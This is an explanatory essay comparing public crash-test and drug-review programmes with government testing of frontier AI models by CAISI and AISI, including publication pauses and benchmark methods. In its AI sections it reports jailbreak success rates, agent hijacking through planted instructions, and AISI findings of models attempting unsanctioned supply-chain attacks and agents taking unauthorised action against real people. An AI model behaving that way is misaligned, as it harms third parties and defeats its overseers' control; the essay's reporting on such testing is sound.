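# Regulators that publish their own test results, compared with the oversight of frontier AI

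## What counts as public test evidence, and who tests frontier AI

Some government agencies routinely publish evidence about named products. A car buyer can look up how a particular model performed in a crash test, and a doctor can read a drug regulator's analysis of the trials behind a new medicine. Governments also test the most capable AI systems, but they publish much less of what they find.

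In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compared US government testing of cars and AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

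Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still published two results on Chinese models the next month, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. By early December, the newest CAISI items on NIST's news list were guidance documents.

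### The testers

According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers federal agencies, CAISI began in 2023 under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and kept similar duties after its first name change. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026), and by November CAISI was officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is the simplest name for all three. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Japan has a similar body, and "AI safety institute" is the usual general term for such bodies.

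The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI systems since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government released in December 2025. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

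### What they test

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The capability needed to qualify rises quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour; by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its protections hold. The simplest kind is like an exam. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and AISI compares models' scores with theirs. Other evaluations give a model tools, such as web search, and a task with several steps, for instance finding the DNA sequences for a design in an online database and assembling them in the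 right order. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. In an AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model's help and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, and testers evaluate them by attacking them. A successful attack through the wording of requests is called a jailbreak. One useful measurement is how much work an expert needs to find one. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request it found a 40-fold difference in the effort required between two models released six months apart.

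A safeguard's effectiveness depends on how the developer distributes the model. Many developers keep a model's trained parameters, called weights, on their own computers and sell access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and NIST notes in its findings on GLM-5.2 that people who do so can bypass the model's safeguards, however well those safeguards performed in testing. Open-weight models have also tended to lag behind the most capable models. Using outside data, AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months in 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. The models a government can most easily obtain are therefore usually slightly less capable than the ones it most needs to understand.

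### What makes a test result public

A public test result is a finding about a named product, published with enough method for outsiders to judge it.

The GLM-5.2 assessment easily meets that definition, since it reports specific findings about one model from one company, Z.ai. Besides comparing the model with GPT-5.2, CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models used for comparison. The full version, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), runs to 21 pages. Its appendices describe the evaluations and how CAISI combined them into a single scale, so a reader who doubts the comparison can examine the method. On that scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about ten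 in every eleven.

For AI, a test result has to name the model's version, because a finding about one version may be a poor guide to another released a few months later. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own report on GLM-5.3, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

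AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains many findings but falls outside the definition because it pools results across models and aims to "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". For example, it reports a 40-fold difference in jailbreaking effort between two models without naming them, although anyone choosing between models would want to know which two they were. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), offers a testing method but no findings about any product.

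"Enough method" is the loosest part of the definition, and it cannot mean every detail. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which seems reasonable for questions about viruses. But it can disclose how many questions there were, who set the human baseline and how often each model tried each task (ten times, unless AISI states otherwise) without enabling misuse. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the extra software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best models with only a basic scaffold. Outsiders would have learned rather little from a score from that period if the scaffold was not described.

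Safety standards and licences are more familiar than public test results and can be mistaken for them. A safety standard is a rule for every product of a kind. NHTSA both writes standards and crashes cars, according to the Associated Press, but buyers can't use a standard to compare two cars that both meet it. A licence is permission to sell a particular product, but outsiders can't examine the basis for the decision unless the regulator also publishes its reasons. The US government has mostly asked frontier AI companies for promises instead. In September 2026 Trump called on them to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and according to the Associated Press his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

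A system card is the developer's own published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. It can be long, technical and frank, and it can even describe tests by a government institute. But the developer decides what goes into it, so readers get the company's account of the evidence, including its account of what the government found.

Confidential government testing can help a developer fix a weakness in its safeguards before launch, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. AISI tests leading systems before and after release and shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In the United States, even the testing rules have been secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News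 published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Four acts

Public testing has four steps: obtaining the product, testing it, judging the result and publishing it. NHTSA does all four for its crash ratings. It obtains the cars, crashes them, converts the measurements into a score and publishes the score under the car's name. Many reputable bodies do only some of these steps.

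Drug regulators do little of the testing themselves. The company that wants to sell a new medicine runs the clinical trials and submits the data. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judge whether the evidence supports approval, and the agency publishes their written reviews of the new drugs it approves. The public gets an independent judgement of the company's trials. This is weaker evidence than an independent experiment, because the regulator depends on the company for the underlying data, but much stronger than the company's word alone.

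With AI, obtaining the model is often the hard part of testing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published the findings online on 17 July. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to start because the model's weights were open. But for a pre-deployment test, which takes place before a model's public release, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power.

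Judging test results is easy to overlook because the judgment often appears in the same document as the measurement. AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model that has been told of a software vulnerability can build a complete working attack on it. They published success rates with 95% confidence intervals. These rates are measurements, and someone still has to judge how high is too high. A crash-test agency makes much of that judgment in advance, through the formula that converts forces on a dummy into a rating.

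In its confidential work, AISI obtains a model, tests it and tells the developer its view, but does not publish that view. The public may later see the result as one unlabelled contribution to a trend line.

### Law, money and custom

An agency can perform all four acts once through luck or enthusiasm. To understand why some agencies perform them every year, one has to ask the same three questions about each programme.

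Public testing depends on whether the law lets an agency obtain the product and publish what it finds. Anyone can buy a car or download open weights, but an unreleased frontier model exists only on its developer's computers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with such models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. This access is voluntary, and having it does not settle whether the tester may publish the results.

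Money for testing may come from a legislature, the regulated companies or a ministry with other priorities, and whoever controls it may object to an unwelcome finding.

No law compels CAISI to release its test results, so publication depends on custom. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes evaluations, voluntary standards, coordination with other agencies and the defence of American interests abroad, but not publishing results about named models. When the reports paused, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to ask that CAISI resume them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

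## What government AI testers have published since 2024

The American and British institutes jointly published their first reports on individual models. They had agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, and later that year they ran pre-deployment tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports came out on 19 November and 18 December 2024, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Neither model had open weights, so both companies must have cooperated. CAISI does not seem to have published a report devoted to an American model since then.

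### CAISI turns to Chinese models

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. NIST announced the results that September in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyberattack tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions.

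Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, said the report showed "American AI dominates". CAISI nonetheless published a finding favourable to a Chinese product on 1 May 2026. In 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the Chinese model cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

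The V4 Pro evaluation also shows how much a government test can add to a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek picked the ones it reported, while CAISI committed to its list before it had any results and included two benchmarks whose tasks were not public. CAISI's estimate also depends partly on its decisions to test five fields and weight them equally.

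In December 2025, between its two DeepSeek reports, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model that CAISI had already tested. CAISI also checked the model's answers for Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

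### AISI publishes trends, and also names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in the same month. The report's pooled results are good evidence of how fast models were improving. AISI found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. On its tests of self-replication skills, which a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

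AISI had already begun to publish findings about named models separately. In November 2025 it reported on how far three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. In spring 2026 it published cyber test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A few weeks later it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish.

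Companies can tolerate findings like these because great capability is also a selling point. AISI's later reports were less comfortable. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

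### More than forty evaluations, five reports

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports on named models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, three DeepSeek models (covered in one report), Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The ratio is rough, because one report can draw on several evaluations. Counting models instead of reports makes CAISI's published share look higher. The five reports evaluated seven models, and the three on Chinese models also included scores for at least eight others, mostly American, for comparison. Even if each of those 15 models counts as a published evaluation, more than half of CAISI's evaluations remained unpublished. This count may also have missed a report or two, since official lists can be incomplete (NIST left the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation off one of its lists of CAISI news), but that would not change the overall result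 much.

Some of the government testers' unpublished work appears in company documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or the companies had less reason or less freedom to mention its findings. CAISI also apparently ran its own tests only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in mid-2026, but it published no report on the results, which would have helped the public judge that drastic decision.

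Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

### The order to stop

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, first reported the pause in June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order on early government access to frontier models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause was to last while the government put the order into effect, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind it. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and sharing its findings inside government.

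The administration gave almost no reasons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which does not explain why one of them should stop publishing. Rivalry between agencies may have played a part, since some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The administration also declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

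In his letter of objection, dated 30 June, Senator Budd accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a proper role. He noted that the executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments. He asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". According to his office, he argued that open findings help later researchers and strengthen American companies. His one example of a useful report was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He defended publication mainly as a way to compete with China, so the White House could have agreed with him and still restored only the reports on Chinese models, not those on American ones.

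OpenAI, which submits models for testing, had called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story. It could want a stronger tester and still prefer that CAISI keep its findings private.

### What CAISI published anyway

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, little more than a month after news of the pause. The assessment is the fullest public example of an American government test of a frontier model.

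CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or adjust the model in response. With this approach, a tester could set the model up badly and report the resulting low scores as the model's weakness. To guard against that, CAISI first reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics problems, a prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

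Some of the scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyberattack, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

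The first column shows scores on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The score is the share of available milestones that a model reaches across all of them. Few readers could tell whether 21.4 is alarming without the American models' scores for comparison. The gap between 21.4 and Mythos Preview's 57.2 looks large, and it is much larger than the statistical error of about one point on each score.

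CAISI wanted to measure each model's greatest ability, so it tested versions of the American models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public can't buy those versions, but anyone could download GLM-5.2, which never refused to continue with any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. The table therefore compares the models' abilities fairly, but it is a poor guide to which one would have been most useful to a criminal that July.

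CAISI used PortBench to check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it as significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI built the benchmark and keeps its tasks private, so developers should not have been able to train their models on them. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but was 36 points behind it on PortBench.

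Familiarity with the public problems probably explains some of that difference, but the two benchmarks also test different skills. Keeping PortBench private makes it harder for developers to game, but it also means nobody outside CAISI can inspect it to see how much each factor contributes.

To combine all these scores, CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of success is

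1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will therefore succeed half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. For the overall scale, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method works well for models that took different tests, but it assumes only one kind of ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software gets a number that describes neither skill. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills, on which GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months earlier.

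AISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The agreement is reassuring, though slightly less so because CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a software framework that AISI wrote.

Z.ai had reported no results on cyber skills, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no company claims to check in those areas. CAISI's own findings there were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks in its tests worked, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests.

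The joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 followed six days later, on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released the model a week before but had not yet released its weights, and NIST says the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

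The institutes' Kimi K3 report did not name the American models that scored higher, whereas the GLM-5.2 report had given separate results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted the omission and reported that the "top" US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The scores in the two reports are also not quite comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other, a difference that is probably too large to be chance, and NIST does not explain it.

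### Since August

CAISI published at least one more named result after the summer. It released an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic. So the Associated Press was not quite right when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The mistake is understandable, because NIST's home page for CAISI, already under the centre's new name, still had only the July assessment of GLM-5.2 in its news box.

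GLM-5.3 has been unusually well examined, with tests by CAISI, Japan's institute and Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and so has an interest in that comparison. Because GLM-5.3's weights are open, anyone can repeat the tests on that model.

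No official seems to have publicly explained how these reports fit with an order to stop. The pause may have been short, it may never have applied to Chinese models, or officials may have made exceptions for them. The timing shows little sign of obstruction. CAISI had published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. It took 31 days for GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, only 7 for Kimi K3.

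An exemption for Chinese models would fit the administration's policy. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI is to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and party talking points and publish the evaluations "as appropriate". An exemption would also fit the absence of any report on an American model since June. But there were none in the 18 months before June either, so the order may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may have formalised what was already happening.

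The worry about misuse explains the selection less well. In both July reports, CAISI said that a Chinese model would help with building cyberattacks and that anyone could download it or soon would be able to. If such findings help criminals, these were among the riskier ones to release. An official could reasonably argue for withholding some details about the best American models because they are more dangerous and a foreign government would pay well for exact knowledge of their limits. It is harder to justify withholding every finding on those grounds, since AISI had published cyber results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring.

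In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and what justified blocking its assessments. CAISI had included those results in both of its 2025 reports on Chinese models, but the GLM-5.2 report has none. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had none either, so CAISI dropped them before the June order. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September. In November the White House was still not answering the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, ABC News reported.

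### Does publication depend on the developer's consent?

The named reports from CAISI up to September 2026 can be set out in a short table.

| Published | Models | Developer | Weights at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with AISI) | Anthropic | Private |
| December 2024 | o1 (with AISI) | OpenAI | Private |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open |
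| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Moonshot AI | Due within days |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open |

Five of the eight reports concern models that CAISI could download, and Kimi K3 had already been released publicly. This might suggest that CAISI publishes only when it doesn't need the developer's permission.

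All six of those models or groups of models are also Chinese, however, so consent and nationality would each explain nearly every row. The few cases that separate the two favour nationality. CAISI could test OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, as freely as it tested DeepSeek's, and did, but only as a comparison in reports about Chinese products. It also tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the form that any customer could use, but published those results only as a yardstick for GLM-5.2. That March, NIST (2026) gave an overview of CAISI's testing that had a separate category for "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Open weights made these reports easier to produce, but the decision to publish them seems to owe more to the instruction in the Action Plan.

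AISI's record is the best evidence that testers can publish findings about models whose weights are private. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis, and has published findings about Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, all closed American models. The version of Opus 4.5 it tested was not yet public. Some of the findings were unwelcome enough that a company with a veto might have wanted to block them.

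AISI still chooses which results to release. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems, but its publications list up to then identified only five closed models as subjects of its reports. The results it has announced for named models since 2025 are about cyber skills and models acting against their instructions. Its pooled trends also cover biology and chemistry, where AISI has found models outperforming experts with doctorates, but its list includes no such result for a named commercial model in that period.

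## Crash-test ratings: tests of cars bought on the open market

NHTSA buys the cars it crashes from dealers, so the maker doesn't choose the car and can't prevent the test by refusing to cooperate. CAISI was similarly free to test GLM-5.2, which it downloaded, but only because Z.ai had chosen to release the weights. A carmaker has no such choice, because any car it sells to the public is also available to the testers.

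Buying the cars also protects the quality of the evidence. If makers supplied them, they could pick unusually well-built ones or adjust them for the test. A car from a dealer is roughly a random sample of what customers get. The main drawback is that testers have to wait until a car is on sale.

### The duty to inform buyers

The US ratings go back to Title II of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act, which Congress passed in 1972. Under what is now section 32302 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must maintain a programme that develops information on crashworthiness, meaning how well a car protects its passengers against injury or death in an accident. The Secretary must also give the public this information in a "simple and understandable form" that lets buyers compare makes and models.

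The law requires the crash ratings, so an official who wanted to end them would have to break it or persuade Congress to change it. CAISI has no equivalent duty to publish, so officials could pause its reports with an instruction.

But the 1972 Act left open which tests to run, how many cars to test and how soon to start. NHTSA, which carries out the duty for the Secretary, did not set up its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) until 1978. In the first tests, in 1979, NHTSA ran cars into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the crash tests in the legal standards of the time. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the cars had to absorb about 36% more energy.

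NHTSA at first published the readings from the crash dummies, which few buyers could interpret. It began using star ratings in model year 1994, according to its *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), the decision that set out the present rating method. It added side crashes in 1996 and rollover risk in 2000.

A 2005 law requires carmakers to print the ratings, even low ones such as two stars, on the price sticker of every new passenger car. NHTSA applied the rule to cars built from September 2007. Once NHTSA tells a company about a rating, the company has 30 days to start printing it on the stickers of the new cars it builds.

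### Ratings and legal standards

New cars must also meet federal safety standards. The maker certifies that its car complies, and the US government does not test and approve each model before sale. If the maker learns that a car does not comply, it must promptly tell NHTSA, recall the car and fix it for free, and it may face penalties if it should have known earlier.

In 2007 NHTSA asked whether makers should be allowed to certify their own star ratings too, which would have produced more ratings sooner. The agency decided against it because a maker could run several tests and report only the best one, and would know which car it was testing. NHTSA also lacked the resources to supervise the makers' laboratories. Self-certification works for the standards because a false certificate can lead to a recall and penalties, but no law provided for these when a rating was false.

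The ratings also demand much more than the standards do. By 2008 the legal frontal test for belted dummies ran at 35 mph, the same speed as the rating test. Yet NHTSA calculated that a car could pass the legal test with a 20% margin and still have a 52.1% risk of injury under the rating formula. That car would get one star, the lowest score, which is given for a risk of 40% or more.

### How a frontal rating is calculated

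Contract laboratories run the crash tests for NHTSA. *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Shultz, 2025) describes one that a laboratory in Ohio ran on 8 April 2025. A 2025 Nissan Murano with 94 miles on the odometer hit the barrier at 56.66 km/h, against a target of 56.3 km/h (35 mph). The driver dummy was the size of an average man, and the passenger dummy was the size of a woman smaller than about 95% of American women.

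The 177-page report gives the dummies' readings and calibration, the position of each seat, the height of each seat belt and the locations of the cameras. That is easily enough detail about the method for an outside engineer to judge or repeat the test.

The first step in the rating is to turn each reading into a probability of injury. NHTSA uses a separate curve for each part of the body. For the neck, engineers combine the force along it and the bending at its top into one number, N, with a legal limit of 1. The probability of a serious neck injury is then

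1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969N)).

The driver's N of 0.242 gives 6.0%, and the passenger's N of 0.621 gives 11.9%. The formula for the head is Φ((ln H − 7.45231) / 0.73998), where H measures how violently the head accelerated and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chest curve uses how far the ribcage compressed, and the leg curve uses the larger of the two thigh-bone forces.

| Part of body | Driver's reading | Driver's risk | Passenger's reading | Passenger's risk |
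|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (H) | 186 | 0.1% | 373 | 1.9% |
| Neck (N) | 0.242 | 6.0% | 0.621 | 11.9% |
| Chest compression | 17.3 mm | 0.9% | 15.1 mm | 1.1% |
| Force on thigh bone | 2,058 N | 0.9% | 1,913 N | 1.3% |
| Combined | | 7.8% | | 15.6% |

The passenger's chest and thigh readings were lower than the driver's but produce higher risks, because NHTSA adjusts those curves for a smaller body.

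The second step combines the four risks into the probability of at least one injury:

P = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh).

The driver's chance of avoiding all four injuries is 0.999 × 0.940 × 0.991 × 0.991, or about 0.922, so the chance of at least one is 7.8%. The same calculation gives 15.6% for the passenger.

Finally, NHTSA divides the result by a baseline of 15%, which was roughly the average risk for drivers in its frontal tests of model year 2008 cars. A score below 0.67 earns five stars, below 1.00 four, below 1.33 three and below 2.67 two. The Murano scores 0.52 for the driver, which earns five stars, and 1.04 for the passenger, which earns three. The average of the two risks is 11.7%, which gives a score of 0.78 and four stars for the frontal crash as a whole. These stars come from applying the 2008 formula to the laboratory's readings and are not NHTSA's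 official rating.

NHTSA calculates a car's overall rating by weighting its frontal, side and rollover scores 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. The weights reflect each crash type's share of injuries to people wearing seat belts.

Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the percentages are less exact than they look. The neck curve comes from paired tests on pigs and dummies, and it gives a 3.8% risk of serious injury even when N is zero. The formula for combined risk also assumes that the four injuries are independent. If the same frail passengers tended to suffer all of them, the true combined risk could be as low as 11.9%, the neck risk alone. NHTSA uses the same method for every car, so such errors matter less for comparing two cars than for predicting a real passenger's injuries.

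A small difference in one measurement can still change a star rating. If the Murano passenger's neck reading had been 6% lower, and everything else the same, that seat would have earned four stars. NHTSA's method calls for only one frontal crash per model, so we can't tell whether a second Murano would have earned four stars. CAISI and AISI have the advantage of testing software, so they can run a task many times and publish a margin of error.

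NHTSA also had to choose how much weight the formula would give each occupant. General Motors wanted drivers to count more than passengers because cars often carry only a driver. Ford proposed a simple average, and NHTSA agreed, partly because it feared that carmakers would otherwise neglect the less-used seats. The agency published both proposals and its reasons, so an outsider who prefers General Motors' weights can recalculate the ratings.

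In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. A small car with five stars in this test may therefore protect its driver less well than a large pickup with four if the two collide. NHTSA warns against comparing frontal or overall ratings across weight classes.

### Testers without a legal duty

Europe's ratings began without a law like the 1972 Act. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory proposed a national programme in 1994. Two years later the Swedish road administration and the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, joined the British government's effort, which became the European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it, but it cannot force car companies to do anything.

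Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven small cars. The Rover 100, whose basic design dated from 1980, got only one star for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe and that no car could earn four stars. Euro NCAP did run its frontal crash at 64 km/h, faster than the 56 km/h of the legal test that Europe was about to introduce. But a Volvo S40 earned four stars in the second round of tests that July.

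The carmakers could not block Euro NCAP's results, and the programme could continue despite their anger because it did not depend on them for cars to test. It has since worked with them more closely. Euro NCAP discussed its first ideas for its 2020 to 2025 plan with the industry before settling the plan, which it published partly as a reference for carmakers.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is funded by car insurers and has no public authority. In 1995 it began rating cars with an offset crash test, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier, and it scores them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. NHTSA's frontal test uses the full width of the car, so the two tests strain the structure and the seat belts differently.

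The Institute has also run tests that NHTSA turned down. Before the 2008 decision, Consumers Union and Public Citizen asked the agency to add an offset crash. NHTSA declined, saying that it needed more research and that such a test might encourage stiffer cars that do more harm to others. Buyers could still get offset results from the Institute. The Institute also wanted a frontal test against a narrow object such as a pole. General Motors opposed the idea, and NHTSA declined it. In 2012 the Institute started a similar test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier.

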